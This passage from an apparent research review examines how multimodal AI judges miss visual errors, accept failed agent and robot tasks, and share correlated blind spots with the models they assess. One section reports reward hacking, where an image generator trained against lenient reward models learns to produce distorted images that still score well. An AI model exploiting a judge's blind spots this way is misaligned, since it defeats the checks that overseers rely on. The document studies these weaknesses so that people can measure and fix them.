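Among generated images, the hardest errors to catch were physically impossible scenes, such as a shadow pointing towards the light or a glass left intact by a fall that should have broken it. Every part of such an image can look right, so the judge has to work out that the whole scene could not happen. Clashing styles and other incoherent scenes were the easiest to catch. When judges had a reference image, faulty lettering and symbols were unexpectedly hard to catch.

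In these tests, the reference differed from the faulty output only in the error, so Khan and colleagues repeated them with newly generated references. Gemini then missed slightly more errors in answers (18.8%) but fewer in images (16.5%), and the share of image errors that Qwen missed fell from 27.8% to 17.3%. The researchers think image judges benefit from a reference that looks different. A simpler explanation may be that a judge gives full marks less often when two images differ in many ways.

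More reasoning helped judges that scored answers one at a time, though a medium amount worked best for images. In pairwise comparisons, low or medium reasoning generally worked better than high. The researchers could not see the models' full reasoning and don't know why. The table comes from the highest settings, so some of its pairwise figures might improve with less reasoning.

Judges sometimes describe an error but fail to penalise it. Khan and colleagues had another model search the Gemini judge's explanations for any mention of a mistake. Counting these mentions as detections raised the number of errors found only slightly, with a larger increase for single scores than for pairwise comparisons. Most of the errors the judge failed to penalise were not mentioned in its explanations.

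### Judges that follow the text

A judge may also rely little on the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two answers to a question about an image, both with and without the image. GPT-4o agreed with people's choices in 66.5% of cases with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models and two benchmarks, including the image never raised agreement by more than about 4 percentage points.

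The judges tended to choose the more informative answer. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, which wasn't visible in the photograph. One answer stated this, while the other included an invented name that was supposedly written on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when given the question directly, correctly answered that the name wasn't visible.

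As a judge, GPT-4o was 59 percentage points less accurate when the more informative answer was wrong than when it was right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 41 points. Informative answers are usually longer, but length explains only part of the gap, which was still 45 points for GPT-4o and 34 for Gemini after Zou and colleagues made the answers equally long. The problem is harder to see on one of the benchmarks because the more informative answer is right in 68% of its pairs. When they balanced the pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than guessing.

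BIRCH, a remedy for this bias, makes the judge first correct the two answers against the image and then compare each original with the corrected version. It reduced the bias by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%. *VIABLE* (2026) similarly reports that judges assessing assistance for visually impaired people diagnosed errors better when a fixed procedure made them extract the visual evidence explicitly.

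A verdict that changes when the image changes doesn't prove that the judge used what the image shows. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had thirteen judges label sentences and told them to ignore the accompanying picture. A picture that fitted the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and a misleading one changed 19.4%. Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of what the picture showed.

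### Two modes of perceptual judgment bias

A judge may accept a false description because it misread the image, or it may read the image correctly and still rely on the description. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often each happens and called the overall problem perceptual judgment bias.

They took a correct answer $r_c$ and made a copy $r_p$ with the same reasoning but a false visual detail, such as the wrong colour or number of objects. If $s(r)$ is the judge's score for an answer, the judge makes an error when

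$$s(r_p) \ge s(r_c).$$

The researchers then asked the judge the visual question directly. They attributed its earlier error to poor perception if it answered wrongly, and to "response anchoring" if it answered correctly, meaning that it had followed the text over its own reading of the image.

| Judge | Poor perception | Response anchoring | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
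| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| The same Flex-Judge after training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

In both untrained judges, more than half of the errors came from anchoring. This resembles Veikherman and colleagues' finding that models often encode visual evidence but don't use it, though here the model can also state what it saw when asked directly. The direct question is an imperfect test because a model that misperceives the image may still guess the right answer, and its error then looks like anchoring.

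The untrained judges rejected more than 80% of the answers that contained both a false visual detail and faulty reasoning. Their accuracy dropped by over 10% when only the visual detail was false. A judge can reject an answer for bad reasoning without checking it against the image, so a test that mixes the two kinds of error can overstate how well the judge detects visual errors.

#### What training changed

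Park and colleagues built a training set of about 3,000 examples, each with an image, a question and three answers. One answer is correct, the second has a false visual detail, and the third has a false detail and faulty reasoning. The judge had to rank them in that order. Its reward was 1 for the right order, 2/3 for swapping two adjacent answers, 1/3 for a worse order and 0 for the exact reverse. For each example, the judge produced five verdicts, and training made the verdicts with above-average rewards more likely.

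Anchoring errors fell by almost half and perception errors by less than a third. The larger drop in anchoring errors is plausible, because the training rewards a judge for relying on what it sees and has a less direct effect on how well it sees. But the test answers seem to have been made in the same way as the training answers, so the judge may have partly learned to recognise this kind of alteration.

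Most of the improvement on a general benchmark did not depend on the new data. The correlation between Flex-Judge's scores and human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.454 after training on ordinary pairs of better and worse answers. It reached 0.458 with pairs from the new data and 0.476 with the ranking reward. The comparison doesn't show how the ordinary training affected perception and anchoring errors.

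### When a low grounding score is a false alarm

Researchers can also keep the answer the same and change the image. A sound judge's verdict should then depend on the facts, not on how they are presented. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to verdicts on whether a task succeeded.

Suppose an explanation of a chart says that a bar stands at 50 when it really stands at 40. If someone edits the chart so that the bar does stand at 50, the judge should change its verdict on the explanation. Khanbayov and Kurban define a grounding score $G$ for such tests:

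$$G = P(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - N,$$

where $N$ is the chance that the verdict changes when they merely re-encode the image without altering its content. A judge that ignores the image scores 0.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is ignoring the image. The judge may use the image but miss the edit. Distinguishing the two cases requires a second measurement on the unedited image. The judge scores a correct explanation and one with a visual error, and the detection rate $D$ is how often it gives the correct one the higher score. If the wording doesn't reveal the error, $D$ should not exceed 50% for a judge that ignores the image.

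The two measurements also show how many edits the judge misses. Assume that its verdict depends on the image only through whether its reading of the relevant detail matches the explanation. Let $\pi_1$ be the chance that it reads the original detail correctly, and $\pi_2$ the chance that it reads the edited one correctly. The judge prefers the correct explanation when it reads the original correctly, so $D = \pi_1$. Its verdict on the faulty explanation changes when it reads the edited image correctly, so $G = \pi_2 - N$. It follows that

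$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (D - G) - N.$$

For GPT-4o, $D$ averaged 0.65 and $G$ averaged 0.43. Missed edits account for 0.13 of the 0.22 difference, and needless changes of verdict account for the other 0.09.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets. In six of the 36 judge-dataset combinations, the judge had a grounding score below 0.20 but detected more than half of the errors in unedited images. Someone who measured only the grounding score might have discarded these judges, wrongly concluding that they ignored the images. The newest judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the highest average grounding score, 0.70, and detected 87% of errors.

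In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 Vision detected every error in a set of only 22 science questions but had a grounding score of zero. Its scores on that set sometimes changed without changing the verdict, so the judge may have responded to some of the edits.

There is weaker evidence that judges miss edits because the edits are hard to see. If that were the main reason, larger edits should change more verdicts. In tests with chart edits of different sizes, three of the four judges showed no such trend, and the fourth showed only a very slight one.

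The objection applies only weakly to Park and colleagues' results, because they changed the answer and left the image alone, much as the second measurement does. In FOCUS, a judge that couldn't see an error still missed something that annotators could see. But the objection does affect the remedy, since telling a judge to rely on the image won't help if it can't make out the detail.

Neither measurement predicted how well a judge chooses among several answers. On questions about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a visually wrong answer in 11% of cases and Llama 3.2 Vision in 71%. Yet Claude's average grounding score was only 0.20, while VisualPRM-8B, which had the second-highest score at 0.57, chose wrongly in 42% of cases. Developers who want a judge to select answers should therefore measure how often it selects wrong ones.

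### When a missed error earns a reward

Errors that a judge misses do more damage in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the model being trained produces more of whatever scores well. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several kinds of reward. These included HPS, a model of human preferences; an object detector; and ORM, a multimodal model that checks whether the image matches the prompt.

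The HPS reward led to garish colours, while the other two rewards led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. All three led to distorted images, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues gave the reward models 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one distorted image:

| Reward model | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Distorted image scored higher |
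|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward, a multimodal judge | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward, the researchers' own | 161 | 2 | 39 |

ORM rarely preferred the distorted image, but it usually gave both images the same score. During training, a tie means the generator is not penalized for distorting an object, as long as the image still matches the prompt.

ArtifactReward is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a narrower task, to detect whether an image contains anything unrealistic. A program refined the wording of its instructions using about 200 labelled images. When Hong and colleagues added it to HPS in training, the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while its aesthetics score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. A small model can therefore catch many distortions that broader rewards overlook when its specific task is to look for them.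 ArtifactReward still preferred the distorted image in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator trained for long enough might learn to produce more images of that kind.

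## Can a model tell from images whether a task was done?

A judge that decides whether an agent completed a task usually sees only screenshots or camera frames, whereas a judge that grades a generated picture sees the whole output. The images may not show the decisive evidence, such as whether the agent saved a file. Judges of task completion also tend to score one attempt at a time, the format in which the judges in FOCUS missed the most errors.

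### Why developers judge tasks from images

The main alternative to judging from images is a program that inspects the result, for example by reading a spreadsheet cell. Someone has to write a program for each task, which is hard when many results are acceptable, as with a logo. People can judge such cases, but slowly. When a robot works outside a simulator, no database records whether the cup is on the shelf. One robot experiment can produce thousands of attempts, so researchers increasingly have a VLM judge each attempt from the instruction and the recording (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026, *FailBench*).

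Developers use a model's verdicts on whether a task was done to score benchmarks, reward models in training and choose which recorded attempts to train on. During a task, an agent or robot may use a verdict to decide whether to go on to the next step or try again. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, all these systems typically treat the verdict as correct.

### Mistakes that the screenshot hides

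*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how often checking programs and a model judge agreed with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. Both used the same checklist. The programs read the application's files, databases and settings. The judge read the agent's action log, viewed screenshots of the steps that seemed important, and could request others. The programs agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed on 95.

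Many important mistakes make only a tiny difference on the screen. In one task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one, which looks almost the same. In another, the signs of failure were an error message in a terminal and a missing output file, but a screenshot shows only part of a terminal's text. Sharper vision might catch the first mistake but not the second. Wei and colleagues don't report how many of the judge's 25 disagreements were of each kind, or how many were false positives.

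The choice of tasks favoured the programs, because the researchers excluded 17 tasks that no program could check fully, such as diagrams in which an arrow must visibly connect two boxes. A judge that looks at the picture may be the only automatic way to check those tasks.

### Programs make mistakes too

The programs had also gone through a round of repairs, before which they agreed with people on only about 85% of the tasks. Wei and colleagues found that the checking program was at fault in 76 of 450 practice runs. One program looked for photo tags in the wrong database of the photo editor darktable, so it marked four of ten criteria as failed although the agent had met them all. An automatic procedure found such faults by comparing the programs' verdicts with a model's, and repaired 68 of the 76.

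The scripts in OSWorld-Verified also reject valid solutions. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people review the runs of two agents. The published figures imply that people accepted about 66% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, while the scripts accepted 56%. For the weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, people accepted about 31% and the scripts 22%.

When a script wrongly rejects a valid solution, a judge that accepts the solution is counted as giving a false positive, which makes the judge look worse than it is. The judge that Cui and colleagues built agreed with the scripts on 83.1% of Claude's runs and with people on 92.9%.

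### How often judges accept failed tasks

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain VLM judge, which reads the recorded run once and gives a verdict, with the paper's own system, also called VeriCUA, which can open files and inspect the application after the agent has finished. Both used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Environment | Failures accepted, plain judge | Successes accepted, plain judge | Failures accepted, VeriCUA | Successes accepted, VeriCUA |
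|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 69.7% | 7.7% | 87.9% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 75.0% | 13.9% | 71.3% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 60.0% | 5.4% | 60.0% |

The reference verdicts came from the benchmarks' own scripts, so some of these false positives may be valid solutions that a script rejected.

#### What a false-positive rate does to the accepted attempts

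Accepting a quarter of failures may sound tolerable, but its effect depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $r$ the share of successes that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts. The share of accepted attempts that really succeeded is

$$\frac{sr}{sr + (1-s)f}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts, and the judge accepts 75% of successes and 25% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 225 successes and 175 failures, so only 56% of the accepted attempts are successes. If the judge accepts only 5% of failures, the number of accepted failures drops to 35 and the share of successes rises to 87%.

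With the first judge, a benchmark would report a success rate of 40% instead of 30%. If attempts were independent, an agent that retried until this judge accepted the result would stop after a failed attempt 44% of the time. The ScienceBoard results are worse than this example. The agent succeeded in roughly 24% of runs, and only 43% of the runs that the plain judge accepted were successes, compared with 77% for VeriCUA.

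The same judge is less useful for a weaker agent. Cui and colleagues tested a judge that saw only the final screenshot. Humans judged that 86% of the Claude runs it accepted had succeeded, compared with only 68% of the UI-TARS runs it accepted. This is a problem for training, which often starts with an agent that fails most of the time.

An imperfect judge can still provide a useful reward. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS with each of several judges, and every judge raised the model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified above the original 22.4%. Their own judge, the most accurate, raised it to 34.3%, and the next best raised it to 30.5%. On 361 tasks, the difference between those two results could be due to chance.

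### How to build a stricter judge

In Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Microsoft researchers describe a judge for web tasks, the Universal Verifier. It works roughly as follows:

1. It writes a checklist from the task alone, before it sees the run. The criteria must not overlap or add requirements that the user never stated.
2. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and examines the few most relevant ones for each.
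3. It scores the checklist from the action log alone and then again with the screenshots, which reveals claims that the images contradict.
4. It looks separately for side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
5. It scores the agent's work separately from the outcome. An agent that a login page blocks can earn full marks for its work, but the task still counts as failed.

The second step addresses a problem with long runs, where a judge that receives every screenshot at once has to find the relevant one, and sending only the last few may leave it out.

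The researchers compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges, from the benchmarks WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, on two sets of runs that people had labelled. They ran each older judge both with its original model and with GPT-5.2.

| Judge and model | Failures accepted, first set | Successes rejected, first set | Failures accepted, second set | Successes rejected, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
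| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The newer model accounts for much of the drop in false positives, but it also made the older judges reject more successes. On the first set, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than either GPT-5.2 version. On the second, it accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes, so part of its advantage there may come from being stricter. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better checklists account for about half of the gain in agreement with people. Judging by the figures, the first set had only about 60 failed runs, so the true false-positive rate could well be several per cent. All the runs came from one small agent, Fara-7B.

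People may miss failures too. Annotators of the second set changed 16.6% of their verdicts after seeing the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. Either they had overlooked something or the reasoning swayed them.

Lenient judges also distort comparisons between agents. WebVoyager's own judge gives GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6% and Fara-7B 74.6%. The Universal Verifier gives them 71.0% and 37.9%, which doubles the gap. The true rates are probably somewhat higher than the Universal Verifier's, since it wrongly rejects about three in ten successes.

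#### Evidence rules and abstention

VeriCUA accepts a run only if it finds direct evidence for every mandatory requirement, and the agent's claim to have finished doesn't count. To reject a run, it needs at least two separate checks that contradict a requirement. Otherwise it abstains, which it did in 18% to 30% of runs. The table above counts abstentions as rejections, which accounts for some of the low false-positive rates.

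Access to files seems to matter less for false positives than these rules do. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached more verdicts when it could read stored files and databases, but its false-positive rate did not change. When a model wrote a checking program for each task without first inspecting the application, the programs accepted 16.9% to 25.9% of failures, little better than the plain judge. They sometimes checked the wrong place for the result.

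### Near misses in long tasks

A judge may have to find one wrong detail among hundreds of screenshots. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, had people record pairs of similar computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps per test item. Swapping the instructions within a pair produced recordings of competent-looking work on the wrong task. In one, the instruction was to draw a triangle in a logo, but the person drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it correctly.

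GPT-5.5 did best on a hard set of 528 items that three other models often misjudged. It accepted 71.8% of correct runs and rejected 90.0% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 80.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.0%, and guessing would score 50%. On the easier items, the two models scored 92.6% and 94.6%. People made the recordings and designed the pairs as near misses, so these figures don't measure how often judges err on ordinary agent failures.

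Some of the errors involve no misreading. In one run, the worker completed the requested project update but posted it to a company-wide channel. Claude accepted the run, perhaps because everything the user had asked for was there.

The final screenshot is not enough to judge whether such tasks were done. A judge scored 49.1% when given only that image and the instruction, and 57.7% when given the instruction and the full action log but no images.

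Some models judged better when they could choose which screenshots to open. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received the whole run at once, with each screenshot shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels, and 80.9% when it could open files itself, viewing about 12 images per run. The shrinking may have hidden small details, but that can't fully explain the results, because Qwen 3.6 27B did better with shrunken images (77.6%) than when it opened files itself (70.4%).

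### Judging robots from video

In robot tasks, the hardest thing for a model to judge is often whether two objects touched. FailBench contains 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, and three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%. Models did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depend on contact. A peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that has gone in, and a gripper can close without touching the part.

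When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success", and more reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the region that shows whether the task succeeded raised the best model's score by about two points. The test doesn't include the newest frontier models, which may do better.

#### Detectors trained for the job

Detectors trained for this task can do very well on data like their training data. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM on simulated robot recordings, half of them paired with the wrong instruction. It correctly classified about 90% of new recordings from the same simulator. It also detected 89% of the failures in another simulator, but that test contained no successes, so a detector that labeled every recording a failure would have scored 100%.

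On real video, the simulator-trained version of I-FailSense was right in at most 62% of cases and recognised only about a third of the successes. After further training on real recordings, it reached 74%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 75% without any special training. In FailBench, the released I-FailSense model scored 50%, the same as guessing. The other four specialised detectors scored between 51% and 63%, below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

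Training a judge on data from the robot it will assess may work better. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter judge on about 52,600 episode records. It was 95.2% accurate on 268 new episodes from one type of robot arm, the SO-101. That figure is a poor guide to its accuracy on a different arm or camera, given how badly other detectors transferred.

#### The dropped part

In *VLM-DEWM*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm pick up a gear and fit it onto a shaft, and made the gear slip from the gripper on the way. VLMs that planned from the current image alone consistently mistook the slip for a completed placement and moved on to the next step. The researchers don't report how often this happened, but these models completed none of the trials.

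A model can misjudge whether a task was done even when it reads the image correctly. An empty gripper could mean that the robot has placed the part, dropped it or never picked it up, so the model also needs to know what the robot was doing before. One research system keeps a record of where objects are and whether the gripper should be holding something, and compares it with the camera images and the readings from the gripper and force sensors. It completed 95% of the trials, and 55% without the record of what the gripper was doing.

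## Do a model and its judge miss the same things?

If a judge misreads a screenshot the same way the agent did, it confirms the mistake instead of catching it. How often this happens depends on each model's error rate and on whether the two models err on the same cases.

### What correlation does to a second check

Suppose a worker (the model that does the task) and its judge each miss a fraction $p$ of cases. Their errors have a correlation of $r$, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases. The share of cases that both miss is

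$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

If $p$ is 10%, the worker and judge both miss 1% of cases when $r$ is 0 and 5.5% when $r$ is 0.5. The independent judge catches 90% of the worker's errors and the correlated one 45%, although both judges are equally accurate overall. A judge's score on a general benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many of a particular agent's errors it will catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the overlap on the worker's actual errors.

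The same problem affects panels of judges. If every pair among $n$ judges has the correlation $r$, the panel carries as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent judges. Nine judges count as about two when $r$ is 0.44, and at that correlation no panel, however large, counts as more than 2.3. This effective number describes how precise the average vote is, which is not the same as how often the majority is right.

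A single correlation can also hide a shared blind spot. Suppose a worker model and its judge both miss every case of one kind, which makes up 5% of the total, and each independently miss about 5.3% of the rest. Each then misses 10% of all cases, and $r$ is 0.47. The judge catches none of the worker's errors on the first kind of case, but nearly all of its other errors.

### Different models, same photographs

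*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared the answers of 17 VLMs from eight families on three sets of image questions. The last column of the table gives the share of questions that the best single model answered correctly but a vote weighted by accuracy got wrong.

| Question set | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Best model right, vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.5% |
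| TextVQA (text in images) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 1.5% |
| GQA (objects and relations) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 6.5% |

Bugaud estimates that the 17 models are equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, using a method that gives a higher figure than the 1.6 to 2.0 from the formula above. On VQAv2, the weighted vote of all 17 models scored 86.7%, barely more than the best single model's 86.3%.

Choosing a judge from another family helps only a little at these correlations. If two models each get 15% of questions wrong, the within-family correlation on VQAv2 implies that both are wrong on 10.8% of questions, and the cross-family correlation implies 9.0%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2.3%. The real benefit may be even smaller, because some "families" contain near-copies, such as one Molmo model with and without a special prompt, and these raise the within-family correlation.

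However, some of these shared errors may not be misreadings. Bugaud did not separate out questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer, and every model would seem to fail on those. GQA accepts only exact matches, so a correct synonym can count as an error. Bugaud also had the models only answer questions, not judge each other's work.

### Answers that ignore the image

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, looked for questions on which several models ignore the relevant part of the image. For each question, a program finds the object that the question asks about and blurs that region, or the whole image if it can't find the object. The model sees the question $q$ with the original image $x$ and with the blurred image $x_\sigma$. The visual sensitivity index measures how far the blur shifts the model's probabilities $f$ for the next word:

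$$\text{VSI} = \text{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x,q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma,q)\big).$$

KL is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Zhang calls a model insensitive to a question if the index is below 0.05.

Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of questions fell below that threshold. The models tended to be insensitive to the same questions. The correlation between two models' rankings of the questions averaged 0.40 overall, 0.51 for models from the same family and 0.37 for models from different families.

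Zhang took 83 images on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive to blur and trained a probe on each model's encoder to test whether the encoder had detected the blur. The probes distinguished blurred images from sharp ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but the models' top answers changed on only 2% to 11% of the images.

This shows that the encoders registered the change, but not that the models overlooked the answer. A blur is easier to detect than the detail in question, and a blurred spoon may still look like a spoon, so the model's answer need not change. Veikherman and colleagues' probes are stronger evidence that models fail to use what they encode, because the probes tested for the right answer itself. Insensitive answers are also often right. Qwen3-VL got about 90% of its least sensitive answers right on the object-detection questions of POPE. On MMVP, the paired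 photographs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, 15% of its least sensitive answers were wrong, compared with 25% of its most sensitive ones.

There is less evidence on joint errors. Zhang found 11 questions to which Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B all gave confident wrong answers that were among the least sensitive to the blur. In the six published examples, each model gave its answer a probability above 99%. In some of these examples, the models answered that a clearly visible object was not there.

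The three models' agreement on the wrong answer is less striking, because models that are all wrong on a yes-or-no question always agree. Two of the three also come from the Qwen family. But 11 may be an undercount, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced unusable output on two thirds of the POPE questions. A heat map shows that joint errors were most common where both models in a pair were insensitive, but Zhang doesn't give the rates needed to calculate $r$.

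### Larger studies of text judges

The most thorough measurements come from text-only tasks, so their figures may not hold for images. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority answer of 100 people per item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

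All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. More complex ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which chose the better of two responses with 91% to 93% accuracy. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Shared errors also affect leaderboards. In one experiment with ten weaker judges, a test that counted every vote separately found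 a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each item once found one in 52%.

Two earlier studies found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models that share a developer or base architecture. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with capability using a measure that also accounts for each model's probabilities. This is a problem for developers, who usually pick the strongest available model as the judge.

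The studies disagree about how much it matters whether judges come from the same developer. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. A panel with only one judge per family had a slightly lower effective number (1.93). Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between Gemini judges (0.40) and frontier judges from different providers (0.42). Bugaud's gap of 0.13 to 0.15 suggests that family matters somewhat more for images, although the near-copies account for part of the gap.

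### Judging the generator's own errors

A judge can accept a visual error without misreading the image. Park and colleagues found this happening when judges followed the text of an answer instead of the image. Correlations between models' answers don't capture these cases, so an experiment has to give judges actual errors made by another model.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, came close. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and photographs, and got 96 wrong. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 mini itself, then judged the answers. These are six of them:

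| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, which wrote the answers | 17.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7% | 60.7% |

GPT-5.4 mini rejected 18% of its own wrong answers, the lowest share of any judge. The other 13 judges rejected 44% of them on average. Gemini 3 Flash rejected even fewer correct answers than GPT-5.4 mini did but more than twice as many wrong ones, so general leniency doesn't seem to explain the difference. Ability may explain part of it, since Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% of the questions correctly by itself and GPT-5.4 mini 52%. Qwen3-VL-2B has the highest rejection rate in the table only because it rejected most answers, both correct and wrong.

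Because the experiment used only one generator, it can't show whether GPT-5.4 mini misses its own errors more often than those of other models. Testing that would take several generators and several judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) had multiple judges rate outputs from multiple visual generators, and found that every model it tested favoured its own outputs. Nine of 12 comparisons between different Qwen-based models also showed a preference for outputs from the same family. These preferences don't establish that the models miss their own errors, since a model can prefer its own style and still notice its mistakes.

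*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a text-only study, defines a more suitable measure. It counts how often a judge rates outputs more favourably than the facts warrant, both for the judge's own outputs and for those of unrelated models. No published experiment seems to do the equivalent for images by reporting how many of each generator's errors each judge misses. FOCUS can't provide this comparison because Gemini models produced all of its outputs.

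A judge is not always lenient toward a model from the same developer. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a text-only study of a system that maintains documentation, a judge from the agent's own family marked 164 of 1,121 statements as incorrect, while a panel from other families marked 57.

#### The worker's explanation

Judges often see the worker's reasoning as well as its answer, which gives the two models another way to share an error. When Cai and colleagues added a plain justification to each answer, the judges' average rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points for wrong answers and 10.7 points for correct ones, so the explanations mostly made judges more likely to accept any answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception and rejected slightly more of the wrong answers.

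This happened even on easy images. In a separate set, the judges answered 93% of the questions correctly themselves but rejected only 84% of deliberately wrong answers, and 77% when those answers came with persuasive explanations. Having judges answer the question before they saw what they had to judge helped on average, but the effect varied by model.

### Where shared errors come from

A model may fail a question because the image is hard for anyone or because the reference answer is wrong. Testing people on the same questions can separate these cases from a weakness of the model. People found the questions in *NaturalBench* and the tests of simple geometry easy, so the models probably didn't fail them because the images were hard to see. Cai and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.4 failed when it had extra time to reason, so the remaining questions were answerable too.

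For text, Kohli simulated judges that had difficulty with the same items but otherwise made errors independently. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's lost accuracy on the main dataset, and no more than about a third on any dataset with a finer division of items. Hossain and colleagues found that correlations between frontier judges hardly changed after adjusting for how hard each item was for weaker models. An equivalent control on Bugaud's photographs would show how much of the 0.53 remains after accounting for item difficulty.

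A shared encoder may also cause models to make the same errors, since LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP failed on the same kinds of detail as CLIP. But it doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Zhang's models from different families tended to be insensitive to the same questions even though their encoders were trained separately. Zhang suspects the cause is the common method of training encoders to match images with text. The study can't test this because it includes no model whose encoder was trained by another method.

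Similar training data can give a model and its judge the same blind spot even when their encoders differ. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that a VLM may fail to recognise a concept that its visual and language parts each represent, if the concept is missing from the paired data used to connect them. Two models trained on similar captions could therefore miss the same concept. If the missing data is the cause, adding the concept to one model's data should improve only that model.

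Language models also share expectations about the world. A model that has learned from text that chickens have two legs may answer "two" for a picture of a chicken with three. An easy way to test for this is to ask the same question without the image. If two models still give the same wrong answer, their shared expectations are the more likely cause. If they give the same wrong answer only with the image, the cause is probably visual.

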